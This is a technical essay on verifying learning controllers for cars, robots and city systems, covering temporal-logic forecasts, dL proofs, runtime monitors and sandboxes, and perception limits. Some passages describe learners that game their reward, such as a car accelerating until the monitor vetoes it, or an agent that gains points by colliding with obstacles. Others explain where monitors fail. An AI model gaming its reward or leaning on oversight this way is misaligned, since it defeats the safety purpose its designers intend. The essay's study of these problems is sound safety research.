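
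### Who decides what is correct

To write a specification, somebody must be able to say what the machine ought to do, and disagreement makes this harder as rules accumulate. Suppose a household assistant follows 100 rules and 95 per cent of people accept each one. If their objections were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of people would accept the whole set. Real objections overlap, so the share would be larger, but a designer can't assume that most people will accept the assistant just because most accept each rule.

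Writing a separate specification for each group of users wouldn't help much. CSSLab reports little variation between demographic groups, such as those defined by race or political leaning. An assistant would instead have to learn each user's preferences, and a proof about the assistant would have to hold while it learns.

A vote is also the wrong way to choose some rules. Medical protocols should follow evidence about what helps patients, even when most people would guess otherwise, so the paramedics' assistant can take its rules from those protocols. At home, a doctor can set the maximum dose, while the older person should normally decide when to eat and whether to call her daughter about a missed breakfast. Stankovic leaves open when an assistant may override its user's common sense. Verification requires an answer, because a rule to always obey the user conflicts with a rule to always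 call an ambulance in an emergency if she refuses one.

City managers face a choice of values that a survey of self-evident truths cannot settle. An accountable body, such as the city council, has to decide whether the rulebook ranks clean air above short journeys or leaves the two unranked.

### A forecast that has to obey the rules

Stankovic and colleagues have built tools for parts of the first half of his architecture. *STLnet* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to train a neural network so that its forecasts respect properties written in signal temporal logic. It distinguishes six kinds of property, and several of its examples are everyday knowledge with numbers added. For example, traffic on a road can't exceed the road's capacity. If ten cars pass one junction on a one-way road, at least ten should pass the next within five minutes. A concert on a Friday will bring at least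 200 more people into the nearby shopping mall within two hours.

The network that makes the forecast is called the student. A second component, the teacher, checks each forecast and, if it breaks a property, finds the closest sequence that satisfies it. In one example, all four values of a sequence must be at least 1, and at least one of the last three must be at most 5. The student predicts 0, 6.1, 7.2 and 0.5. The teacher has computed the three ways to satisfy the property, depending on which of the last three values is the low one. Making the second value the low one would require changes totalling 2.6, the third 3.7, and the fourth only 1.5, so the teacher returns 1, 6.1, 7.2 and 1.

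During training, the student's forecast ω̂ is penalised for its distance L both from what really happened, ω, and from the teacher's corrected version, ω′:

$$\mathit{loss} = \beta\,L(\hat{\omega},\omega) + (1-\beta)\,L(\hat{\omega},\omega').$$

The constant β sets the balance between the two. Ma and colleagues report that, in tests on city data, forecasts satisfied the properties about four times as often and were about 18.5 per cent more accurate. The gain in accuracy suggests that the properties mostly described the data correctly.

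Once training is over, engineers can use either component. The teacher corrects any forecast that violates the properties, so every forecast it returns satisfies them. The student is faster, but its forecasts are not guaranteed to satisfy the properties. The teacher's guarantee covers only the forecast, so if three of the ten cars park between the junctions, the corrected forecast is still wrong.

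It therefore matters whether a property states a fact about the world or a requirement. *STLnet* gives the example that there should be at least one patrol car around a school every day. If the network is allocating patrol cars, the teacher ensures that it sends one. If the network is forecasting where the cars will be, the teacher adds a car that may never come, and the forecast hides from the city that the school may have no patrol car. In verification terms, a forecaster should have to obey facts from E but not requirements from Φ. A tool that gives advice can obey both, which is closer to what Stankovic has in mind for the paramedics. But *STLnet* works on sequences of numbers, and its method for finding the closest permitted sequence does not carry over directly to advice in words.

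*GradSTL* (2025), which continues research on training networks with signal temporal logic, stresses that a constraint is useful only if the samples reflect the underlying process well enough. The same difficulty arises when a hand darts past a robot between two readings.

### Checking a bundle of futures

A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain the future is. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020) examines 2.9 million air-quality records from 437 stations in China and about 515,000 traffic counts from 1,490 street segments in New York. Stretches of data with the same average air-quality levels for five hours often diverged widely over the next five. Small changes to a requirement also changed how many stretches met it. At one location, 2,807 ten-hour stretches stayed below an air-quality index of 50 throughout,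 and raising the limit to 51 added 88 more.

Their monitor therefore checks a flowpipe, which is a range of possible future values at each time step. They run the forecasting network many times, randomly switching off or reweighting some of its connections so each run gives a different forecast. At every time step they fit a normal distribution to the results and take the interval for a chosen confidence level, such as 95 per cent. The flowpipe strongly satisfies a requirement if every value in the intervals it covers meets it, and weakly satisfies it if some values do. Suppose the index must stay below 50 and the intervals for the next two hours are 38 to 46 and 44 to 53. The requirement holds weakly but not strongly, because the second interval includes values both below and above 50. Ma and colleagues recommend strong satisfaction for safety and weak satisfaction for softer aims such as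 saving energy.

The monitor can also calculate the confidence levels at which a requirement holds strongly. In one example, a quantity must stay above 8 for three steps and fall below 10 at least once. The upper limits for staying above 8 are 20, 49 and 68 per cent at the three steps, so the lowest, 20 per cent, applies to the whole period. The second condition holds up to 55 per cent, so the combined requirement holds strongly only below 20 per cent.

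These percentages are not the probability that the requirement will hold. If six hourly forecasts each had an independent 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, all six would do so only 74 per cent of the time. The published definition also seems to make the flowpipe too narrow. It divides the spread of the forecasts by the square root of the number of runs, which gives an interval for their average, not for individual futures. With 100 runs, the flowpipe would be a tenth as wide as one based on the full spread, and further runs would narrow it without adding knowledge about the city. The calculation of confidence levels is inconsistent with this definition because it uses the full spread.

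Ma and colleagues also use the monitor's verdicts to choose how the network estimates its uncertainty. On the real data, the monitor's verdicts matched those on what actually happened more closely with this method than with six other selection methods. They then tested the monitor in a simulated city with 10 services and 390 requirements, where it checked 130,000 flowpipes in about 281 seconds in one case. Waiting times for emergency vehicles and the number of waiting vehicles improved significantly against two baselines in the simulation, but the experiments did not show the same benefit in a real city.

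The paper's theorems guarantee that the monitor evaluates a given flowpipe correctly, but not that the real future lies inside it. If a power cut unlike anything in the training data puts out the traffic lights, traffic can leave the predicted range, and the monitor will still report that the requirement is strongly satisfied until new readings arrive.

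## Learning to drive behind a proven safety monitor

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A car that learns to drive this way can make mistakes on a road, whereas a forecaster like the one in the previous section makes its training mistakes only in a computer. The designer chooses a set of actions and a reward, a number the learner receives after each action. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how the learner tries actions, observes how whole sequences of them turn out, and then more often chooses the ones with good outcomes.

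Suppose a car approaching a stop sign can only accelerate or brake. It earns a point for every metre of progress and loses 1,000 points if it crosses the line. It isn't told where to start braking, so it learns by crossing the line. A bigger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the car receives the penalty only after crossing and must still learn which earlier decision caused it.

Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but the result is only as good as the simulated physics. The car also can't try everything, because there are infinitely many combinations of position and speed. André Platzer, the computer scientist who developed differential dynamic logic (dL), concludes that any guarantee needs an explicit model of the system. In his approach, engineers prove once which actions are safe in the model, and the learner can then try any of them.

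### The stop sign as a program

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) models the car as a three-line program. Platzer uses a stoplight rather than a sign, but the mathematics is the same.

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{control} &\equiv a := -b \;\cup\; (?C;\ a := A)\\
\mathit{motion} &\equiv \{t' = 1,\ x' = v,\ v' = a\ \&\ t \le \epsilon \wedge v \ge 0\}\\
\mathit{car} &\equiv (\mathit{control};\ t := 0;\ \mathit{motion})^*
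\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the controller. The symbol := gives a variable a new value, so a := A makes the car accelerate at rate A, and a := −b makes it brake at rate b. The symbol ∪ marks a choice the model leaves open. The question mark marks a test, and a run continues only if the condition C is true at that moment. Braking has no test, so the car may always brake.

The second line describes the motion, with a prime marking a rate of change. The clock t advances at rate 1, the position x changes at speed v, and the speed changes at rate a. The conditions after the & ensure that the controller runs again after at most ε seconds and that the car never rolls backwards. In the third line, the controller runs, the clock resets to zero, and the car moves, in that order. The star repeats this sequence any number of times.

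Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) point out in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* that nothing changes in such a program unless the program specifies how. The acceleration therefore stays constant between decisions, and the sign never moves. Like the event calculus, this convention avoids the frame problem by treating the specified changes as the only ones, so the model leaves out gusts of wind unless somebody adds them.

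Leaving the choice open lets one proof cover many drivers. A nervous driver who brakes early and an impatient one who accelerates whenever C allows it both follow this program, and so does a learning algorithm that picks only permitted actions. The safety theorem is

$$v^2 \le 2b(m-x) \wedge A \ge 0 \wedge b > 0 \;\rightarrow\; [\mathit{car}]\; x \le m.$$

The square brackets mean "after every run of the program". If the car starts out able to stop before the sign at position m, it never passes the sign. Angle brackets, as in ⟨*car*⟩, mean "after at least one run", and designers use them to state that the car can reach a given place.

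The theorem holds if C is the condition from the first section:

$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon v).$$

For a car travelling at 10 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 6 m/s² and decide every tenth of a second, the right-hand side is 116.16. Dividing by 2b = 12 gives about 9.7 metres. If the car braked at once, it would need 8.3 metres.

### Why the proof needs the condition

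The program can repeat any number of times, so the proof needs an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every round preserves. A suitable invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car can still stop in time. It is true at the start by assumption, and it implies x ≤ m because v² is never negative. To prove that every round preserves it, we use the dL rule for ∪, which splits the proof into one for braking and one for accelerating.

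Call R = 2b(m − x) − v² the car's reserve. Its rate of change follows from the equations of motion:

$$R' = -2v(a+b).$$

When the car brakes, a = −b and the reserve stays constant, so a car that could stop in time still can. When it accelerates, the reserve shrinks at the rate 2v(A + b). Over ε seconds, as the speed rises, the reserve shrinks by (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv) in total. Condition C requires the reserve to be at least that large before the car accelerates.

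Without C, the proof can't be completed because it requires a false arithmetic claim. For example, if the car is 9 metres from the sign and travelling at 10 m/s, its reserve is 8, but accelerating for a tenth of a second uses 16.16. Even with maximum braking after that, the car would stop 68 centimetres past the sign.

A failed proof can thus help an engineer find the missing condition. In *KeYmaera X*, a set of tutorial slides that uses the stop sign as an example, Fulton (2017) recommends eliminating variables from the stuck claim until only the required assumption is left. He adds that most early proof attempts fail because they leave out something obvious, such as the rule that the car doesn't drive backwards or the limit on the clock. The prover helps bring out this common-sense knowledge, which nobody would think to mention to another person.

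A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. The test in Platzer's 2012 article has x − m where his other formulas have m − x, apparently by mistake. The wrong sign makes the left-hand side negative whenever the car is short of the light, so the test always fails and the car may only brake. The safety theorem is still true. Platzer also states a liveness property, that for every point p there is a position of the light for which the car can pass p. This wouldn't expose the mistake either, because the light could be far behind the car.

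### From the proof to the car's computer

KeYmaera X is the current theorem prover for dL. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports that the prover's correctness depends on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and that researchers have checked the logic's rules in two other provers. KeYmaera X calls outside programs for the arithmetic at the end of a proof. Users must either trust these programs or use certificates instead, which work only for problems of moderate size. No algorithm can prove every true statement in dL, so people often have to supply an invariant.

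The theorem is about a program that models the car, so it covers a real car only if that car behaves as the model says. Platzer points out that renaming the file of a verified bouncing-ball model to "car.kyx" doesn't make any car safer. To close this gap between model and car, he and Stefan Mitsch developed ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into runtime monitors, with a proof that each monitor fits the model.

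A controller monitor checks a decision before the car carries it out. For the stop sign it would amount to

$$\big((a^+ = A \wedge C) \vee a^+ = -b\big) \wedge x^+ = x \wedge v^+ = v \wedge m^+ = m,$$

where the plus signs mark the values after the decision. The controller may choose to accelerate if C holds, or to brake, and it may not alter the position, the speed or the sign. That last part looks superfluous, but it would catch a software fault that overwrites m.

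After the car acts, a model monitor checks whether it moved as the physical model predicts. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second, its speed should drop from 10 to 9.4 m/s. If the speedometer shows 9.7, the brakes are achieving only 3 m/s², and the monitor reports that the car's motion doesn't match the model. This report may come too late, because a car that began to brake 8.3 metres from the sign needs 16.7 metres to stop at this rate.

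Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so a practical model must allow for error. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, add a disturbance to the acceleration that can take any value within fixed bounds. If the disturbance can reach 1 m/s² in the wrong direction, the car in the example needs 11.6 metres instead of 9.7 before it may accelerate. They insist on covering every value within the bounds because a disturbance with a 5 per cent probability is likely to occur at some point on a long drive.

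ModelPlex monitors are formulas about real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can compute with in reasonable time. VeriPhy translates them into machine code through a chain of proofs, so the safety theorem also holds for the code. This code forms a sandbox around an unverified controller, passing on each permitted action and replacing any other with a safe fallback, here braking. The design resembles the older Simplex scheme, which also has a simple backup, but its monitors are derived from a proof and also check whether the physical system behaves as the model predicts.

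Separating the controller from the proof also keeps the proof manageable. Platzer gives the example of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that takes its advice from an optimised table. Writing out the table in the model would have produced about half a trillion cases. A learned driving policy could easily be as unwieldy, but a sandbox only has to check the action the policy proposes.

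*The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* claims that this chain provably reduces the safety-relevant control error to zero, provided that sensor errors stay within known bounds. This condition is important because the monitor compares the car's position with whatever value of m the camera supplies.

### Learning inside the sandbox

Letting a car learn freely in a simulator and adding the sandbox only for the road is simple, but the car may then drive badly because its actions were never vetoed in training. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer proposed using the monitors during training, in a method they call Justified Speculative Control. At each step, the algorithm first uses the model monitor to check whether the last movement fitted the model. If it did, the learner may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor permits.

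As long as the equations of motion are accurate, the car never breaks the safety rule during training, and the driving policy it learns is also safe. Learning is faster too, because the monitor rejects a bad action immediately, so the learner doesn't have to wait for a crash and trace it back to a decision several seconds earlier. Platzer describes the improvement as significant. He still advises leaving the monitors on after training, because learning software is hard to implement without mistakes.

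When sensor readings no longer match the model's predictions, Justified Speculative Control lets the learner choose any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong. A refined version rewards the learner for reducing the difference between the predictions and the readings. In the 2018 experiments, this quickly brought the learner back to situations that the model covers.

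That observation is encouraging, but no proof supports it, and the reward could do harm in some cases. On a wet road, for example, a car may accelerate as the model predicts but brake only half as well as predicted. Rewarding small prediction errors would then encourage the learner to accelerate.

A later test of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, illustrates the risk. The effect of each command was multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed the same within an episode but could change between episodes. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) compared the 2018 method with a new one over 1,000 training episodes. There were 204 crashes with the 2018 method and none with the new one.

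### Keeping several candidate models

The new method starts with a set of models, each with its own proof and monitors, and assumes one is accurate. At every step it discards the models whose predictions didn't match the last observation. The learner may then choose any action that all the remaining models permit.

For the car at the stop sign, the candidates could be three road surfaces on which full braking has different effects. The figures below are for a speed of 10 m/s, with the same acceleration and decision interval as before.

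| Candidate | Braking rate | Distance needed before accelerating | Speed after braking for 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 6 m/s² | 9.7 m | 9.40 m/s |
| Damp road | 4.5 m/s² | 12.6 m | 9.55 m/s |
| Wet road | 3 m/s² | 18.4 m | 9.70 m/s |

At first the car has to obey the wet-road model and may not accelerate within 18.4 metres of the sign. If it taps the brakes well before that point and its speed drops to 9.4 m/s, it can discard the two models that predicted a different speed and use the shorter distance. Fulton and Platzer have the learner seek out such experiments by sometimes choosing a safe action for which the models predict different results.

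The safety proof is short. The accurate model always predicts correctly, so the method never discards it, and every action the car takes must satisfy that model's monitor. Identifying the accurate model is harder. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car will eventually identify it with probability one if, in every situation and for each wrong model, there is a safe action that would show that model to be wrong.

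An experiment that rules out one model can make it impossible to tell the others apart. In one counterexample, a controller may set x to 0 or 1 once, at the beginning. Three models predict that x then stays constant, grows steadily at rate 5, or grows in proportion to its own size. Starting from 0 can rule out steady growth, but the other two models predict that x stays at 0 forever. Starting from 1 would have separated all three.

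The method gives no guarantee when every candidate model is wrong. On ice, the car might brake at only 1.5 m/s², and a tap on the brakes would bring its speed to 9.85 m/s. This fits none of the three models, so the car discards them all. The published algorithm then permits every action, because no model remains to rule any out. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests switching to an unverified model as a last resort. A simpler fallback for this car would be to keep braking. It might not stop in time, but testing the brakes far from the sign would at least have revealed the problem early.

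Road conditions can also change during a drive. A car that has established that the road is dry discards the wet-road model, but it may drive onto wet leaves 50 metres later. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that one model stays accurate. The cruise-control test didn't cover it either, because the unknown factor was constant within each episode. Fulton and Platzer do restore the full set of models when the car moves on to a new task. In one of their simulations, a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian, who may stay on the pavement or step onto the crossing. An engineer could restore the models more often, say every few seconds, but the car would then drive more cautiously.

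The candidates come from "verification-preserving model updates," which change a model and its proof together. One update adds a disturbance and adjusts the controller to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A third learns simple equations of motion from recorded data and generates a controller with a proof. These updates help only when an engineer can guess how the model might be wrong.

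The experiments were also less rigorous than the theorems. Fulton and Platzer simplified the continuous motion into discrete steps and translated the monitors into Python by hand. They note that VeriPhy could remove both sources of doubt, but they did not use it in these tests.

### Other shields, and proofs about the learner itself

A shield, such as the VeriPhy sandbox, is a monitor that also replaces a rejected action with a permitted one. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues used shields built from temporal logic to keep reinforcement learning safe. Fulton and Platzer describe that method as combining a safety specification with a simplified model of the environment to decide which actions to allow. The model is an automaton, a set of separate states with transitions between them.

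Such a shield suits rules about events. For example, the rule that a car must stay stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals end needs only a few states. Fulton and Platzer object that the method can't express continuous motion, which limits its use for cars and robots. An automaton for the stop sign would have to divide distance and speed into steps and round them conservatively. The exact condition barely allows a car at 10.1 m/s with 9.9 metres left to accelerate. With steps of one metre and one metre per second, the automaton would treat it as a car at 11 m/s with 9 metres left and forbid it to accelerate. Steps of a centimetre and a centimetre per second would solve this, but covering 200 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s would require 40 million combinations of distance and speed.

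A proof can also allow for knowledge that the car acquires later. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a dL model in which a vehicle's braking is affected by an unknown function f(x) of its position, such as the pull of a downhill slope. The vehicle keeps an upper limit y on f(x) and lowers it whenever a measurement gives a lower limit. Between measurements, it raises y by k for every metre it travels, where k is the most that f can change per metre.

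Suppose a vehicle's brakes achieve 6 m/s² on level ground and the steepest slope anywhere reduces this by 2 m/s². With only this information, the safety monitor must assume braking of 4 m/s², so the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the slope here is known to reduce braking by at most 0.5 m/s², and this reduction can grow by at most 0.04 m/s² per metre, it will be at most 1 m/s² over those 12.5 metres. The monitor can then assume braking of 5 m/s², which stops the vehicle within 10 metres. One proof covers every value of the limit on the reduction, so the monitor can become less strict without a new proof. The proof assumes that the limits are correct. A sudden patch of ice would violate the limit on how quickly the reduction can grow.

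A verifier can instead try to prove that the learned controller is safe without a monitor. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer applied this approach to neural networks in 2024. The proof must show that the network's output would pass the controller monitor in every situation within a given range. Suppose a simple learned rule accelerates the car whenever its distance to the sign in metres is at least twice its speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s the rule requires 20 metres, far more than the 9.7 the car needs to accelerate safely. But the rule also lets the car accelerate from a standstill one centimetre from the sign, even though it needs 1.3 metres.

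If the rule requires an extra ten centimetres, it satisfies the condition at every speed up to about 22 m/s. It fails again at 25 m/s, where the car needs 55.4 metres and the rule requires only 50.1. A test at ordinary city speeds would probably miss both faults. A typical neural network behaves like very many of these straight-line rules, each valid for a small range of inputs, and the verifier has to compare all of them with a condition that contains v².

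If the network is proven safe directly, its actions never need to be vetoed. But any further training requires a new proof, whereas a network in a sandbox can keep training without one. The car would still need a model monitor, because a proof about the network can't establish that the brakes work.

### Objections

One complaint about monitors is that they make a car too cautious, because a proof has to allow for the worst case and small allowances add up. If the car at the stop sign decided every half second instead of every tenth of a second, it would need 15.3 metres of room before it could accelerate. A monitor may also raise false alarms if engineers simplified its formula. Fulton and Platzer mention work by Jansen and colleagues in which the constraints adapt when they prevent the system from making progress. Adapting a constraint is reasonable when data show that it was stricter than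 necessary, as with the slope, but it would be reckless if the only evidence were that the car was not making progress.

Platzer warns that a learner can come to depend on the sandbox. A car that is never allowed to make a dangerous choice doesn't find out what would have happened. If its reward depends only on progress, it may learn to accelerate until the monitor intervenes and then brake at 6 m/s², making an emergency stop at every junction. This behaviour satisfies the theorem, but it would be miserable for the passengers and might be dangerous, because the model doesn't include a car behind. Platzer suggests letting the learner explore forbidden actions in a simulator. A designer could also penalise the learner each time the monitor blocks an action, so that it learns to keep its own safety margin.

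A test in the wrong place can hide a danger. Quesel and colleagues warn that a test should discard a run only if that run is impossible in the real system. *Safe AI for CPS* and the stop-sign model use tests to restrict what the controller may do. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), a safety controller follows the main controller's requests until they become unsafe and then brakes at 5 m/s². One test in its model restricts where the car may have to stop, discarding every run in which that point is too close even for full braking. The model needs some assumption like this, because no controller can stop a car in less than its braking distance, but it means the proof doesn't cover a child who steps out just in front of the car.

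The hardest objection concerns knowledge that nobody can write as an equation. The stop-sign theorem, read literally, means the car may never pass the sign. When its turn comes, the car needs a new value of m further down the road. Platzer refers to models in which m moves as the car receives permission, and the proof still works for them. But at a junction with four stop signs, permission may be another driver's nod, or a police officer may wave the car through while a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. The monitor can't determine which stopping point a sensible driver would choose, although it can enforce any of them.

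The prover gets stuck when somebody leaves out an assumption that the stated conclusion needs, as it did with the clock and the brakes, so the engineer notices. It doesn't reveal that a conclusion is missing. For example, a proof of x ≤ m can succeed even if the car runs over a cyclist two metres before the line, because the car still satisfies x ≤ m.

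## Connecting a proof to what the camera sees

The monitor at the stop sign needs a distance and a speed, but a 256 by 256 pixel colour image is only a list of 196,608 brightness values. Fulton and colleagues tried to solve this grounding problem for an Atari game before anyone attempted it on a road.

### Finding the coyote

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs along a road, collects birdseed for points, and must avoid a coyote and passing cars. Fulton and colleagues' system, FOSSIL, learns to play by reinforcement learning. Before each move, it locates the bird, the coyote and the cars by template matching, which searches the image for regions that resemble a sample picture of each object. A monitor uses their coordinates to rule out dangerous moves, and the learner chooses among the rest.

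In an example from IBM's *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs*, a patent that appears to describe the same system, the bird is at x = 100, y = 124 and the coyote is at x = 130, y = 129. One rule forbids moving right when the coyote is less than 31 pixels to the right and less than 6 pixels above or below. The differences are 30 and 5, so the bird may only go left, up or down. If the template matcher placed the coyote one pixel further right, this rule would let the bird move right, towards it.

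A human expert has to label only one image. The software cuts out the objects and pastes them onto the background in random places to produce more training images. Many of these contain overlapping objects, because a car in the game can partly hide the coyote.

The birdseed has no symbol. The safety rule mentions only the bird, the coyote and the cars, so its truth doesn't depend on where the seed is. The learner still receives the whole image and can learn from the score that seed is worth collecting. If it overlooks some seed, it loses a few points, but overlooking a car can kill the bird, so it makes sense to focus the labelling on the objects in the safety rule. The expert must know in advance which objects those are, though, and this is harder in a kitchen than in a game, because a cup that hardly matters to a robot's safety rules becomes important when somebody fills it with hot coffee.

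According to the patent, the system kept to its safety rules in most Road Runner training episodes, but not all, because the template matcher made mistakes. It also scored less than an unconstrained learner, partly because the bird earns more near the end of the first level by sacrificing a life to get birdseed than by finishing. The score was also lower because the designers had made the rules extra cautious to allow for the matcher's errors.

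The patent also states that the rules use the vocabulary of dL but come without proofs. The expert derives the rules by hand from the requirement that the bird never occupies the same position as a car or the coyote. This requirement appears to contain a mistake, since one of its four comparisons is between the bird's x and the coyote's y. If both animals were at x = 100, y = 124, the formula would classify them as safely apart because 100 differs from 124.

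### Penalties and learned rules

Fulton and colleagues tested whether penalizing a learner for every blocked action teaches it to avoid danger without relying on the monitor. The penalties reduced the system's overall performance and did not guide it away from unsafe states.

The test described in the patent used a simpler game in which a plus sign collects Xs and avoids Os. After training, the experimenters made the Os larger than the monitor's rules allowed for, to see whether the penalties had taught the learner to keep a margin of its own. The penalties made the results worse in both the original and altered games. The patent mentions that strong penalties can make a learner overly cautious, which may partly explain this. One toy game is weak evidence against penalties in general, but a designer shouldn't assume that they will work.

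The second experiment changed the rules instead of the reward. A modified system, FOSSIL+, starts with a list of its possible actions but has to learn what they do. The patent describes a method of this kind. The learner tries each action once, records how the coordinates change, and afterwards permits an action only if the requirement would still hold after the worst changes observed so far. For example, if moving right has shifted the agent by 1 to 5 pixels and an obstacle has always moved 2 pixels left, the agent may move right towards the obstacle only when it is more than 7 pixels away.

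Fulton and colleagues report that FOSSIL+ built far better constraints than those they had assumed in advance, though they call the experiments exploratory. Their graph compares reward during training, which doesn't measure safety. The patent's method also checks only one step ahead. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers about a metre in a tenth of a second, so a one-step rule would let it accelerate when it is two metres from a stop sign, although it needs 8.3 metres to stop. According to the patent, such a rule is not enough in some settings, and planning several steps ahead is a possible remedy.

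### Allowing for errors in the proof

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) developed the idea further. Their monitors for the driving and navigation tasks were based on dL models that other researchers had already verified. They also replaced the template matcher with a neural network that finds the centre of each object, and trained it with one picture per object and one background.

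They assume that the detector's errors stay within a known bound. If the measured distance to a stop sign can be wrong by at most δ metres, the monitor subtracts δ before it applies the usual condition:

$$2b(m-x-\delta) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(A\epsilon^2 + 2\epsilon v).$$

The car in the previous section, travelling at 10 m/s, needed a gap of 9.7 metres before it could accelerate. If the measured distance could be wrong by half a metre, it needs 10.2 metres. Hunt and colleagues illustrate the method with a similar model, but they apparently reverse a sign, so their vehicle drives away from the obstacle and would be safe at any acceleration. Their experiments used other models.

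They compared an ordinary reinforcement learner with the same learner behind a monitor. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions without monitor | Unsafe actions with monitor | Final reward without monitor | Final reward with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
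| Clear up objects among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, a learner without a monitor can benefit from hitting an obstacle, because the collision removes the obstacle and scatters new objects that earn points. Both learners did poorly in the last two tasks, so their similar rewards don't show much about how much the monitor hurts performance. The zeros are more impressive, but the games consist of a few simple shapes that are easy to detect because they always look much the same.

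Hunt and colleagues also prove that the best policy a learner can find while the monitor restricts its actions is the best of all safe policies. A policy is "safe" here if the monitor permits every action it takes, so an overcautious monitor can still reduce the reward.

Their safety theorem is weaker than it appears, because it concerns the positions that the detector reports and assumes that these change as the equations of motion allow. Suppose a car moves one metre between two images, and the detector places it 20 centimetres too far back in the first and 20 centimetres too far forward in the second. The car then seems to have moved 1.4 metres. Both errors are well within the half-metre bound, but the equations rule out this movement, so the theorem does not apply. A car that brakes whenever the condition above fails would still be safe, because the condition already allows for the worst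 error. To prove this, the model needs separate variables for the true distance and the measured one.

In 2020 Hunt and colleagues called their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In the conference version, which has the same title, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) described the assumption about the detector as strong. They wrote that there was no method for verifying that a detector's errors stay within a bound, and no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail.

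The second assessment is right. Their detector lists an object only if it gives at least a 0.5 probability that the object is there. A pedestrian at 0.49 is left off the list, and increasing δ doesn't help, because the monitor has no position to subtract it from. Increasing δ also doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, where an answer is either right or wrong, as when a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

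### What would correct vision mean?

Nobody can write down exactly what a person looks like to a camera, so engineers might instead label a million images by hand and require the detector to agree with the labels. The labels specify the right answer only for those images.

Fulton and colleagues suggest starting with partial properties that matter for control. One is object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when something hides them. For a pedestrian whom the detector has found, it might read

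$$G(\mathit{tracked} \Rightarrow (\mathit{tracked}\;U\;\mathit{clear})),$$

where *tracked* means that the software counts the pedestrian as present, and *clear* means that the camera has a full view of everywhere she could have gone and she isn't there. The formula has the same shape as the school-bus rule. With it, a car would keep allowing for a child who has disappeared behind a parked van.

The detector's output can also be checked for physical plausibility. A car travelling at 50 m/s moves 1.7 metres between images if the camera takes 30 a second, so if a car appears to jump ten metres between images, the detector has made a mistake. The detector's output should also stay the same under certain changes of lighting or rotation. Fulton and colleagues cite work in which Pei and others verified properties of this kind for images used in steering.

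A program can check much of this without knowing what is in the scene, because it only has to compare the detector's outputs with one another. It therefore misses mistakes that are consistent. For example, the detector may mistake a life-size photograph of a woman on the side of a bus for a person in any light, and the photograph doesn't vanish or jump. The program would also miss the error of the car that failed to detect a stop sign behind a branch and took the next one as its stopping point. The car measured the second sign's position correctly, and a check for object permanence only covers objects that the detector has already found.

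Proving such properties in advance, instead of checking them while the car drives, would require new tools. Verifiers for cyber-physical systems are good at analyzing behavior over time, but a typical model has only 10 to 15 differential equations, according to Fulton and colleagues. Verifiers for image networks can handle far more inputs but don't model how one image follows from another.

### Spilling a bag of sweets

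Some hazards are easy to recognise but very hard to define. For example, a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets shouldn't spill them. A formula for spilling would need the position of every sweet and a model of how the bag bends, and the camera can't see inside the bag. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled onto the table. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore label images as failures or non-failures and train a classifier on them in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

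Recognising a spill isn't enough, because by then the robot can no longer prevent it. The robot has to recognise the earlier moment at which a spill becomes unavoidable. Control engineers calculate such moments by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. A function ℓ gives each state s a number, which is negative if s is a failure. The value of a state is then

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\},$$

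where f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a. V is negative if the robot has failed already, or if it will fail whatever it does.

For example, a block can stand upright (ℓ = 1), tilt past its balance point (ℓ = 0.4) or lie flat (ℓ = −1). The tilting block hasn't fallen yet, but if the robot can't catch it, every action ends with the block flat, so the tilting state has a value of −1. The robot can leave an upright block alone, so that state has a value of 1.

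Nobody has equations that give f for a soft bag. So Nakamura and colleagues train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a shorter description, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. They then train another network to approximate V in this predicted world. If an action would lead to a state whose value is too low, their latent safety filter replaces that action with the one it rates safest. The filter is a shield that uses learned networks instead of a written specification and a proved model.

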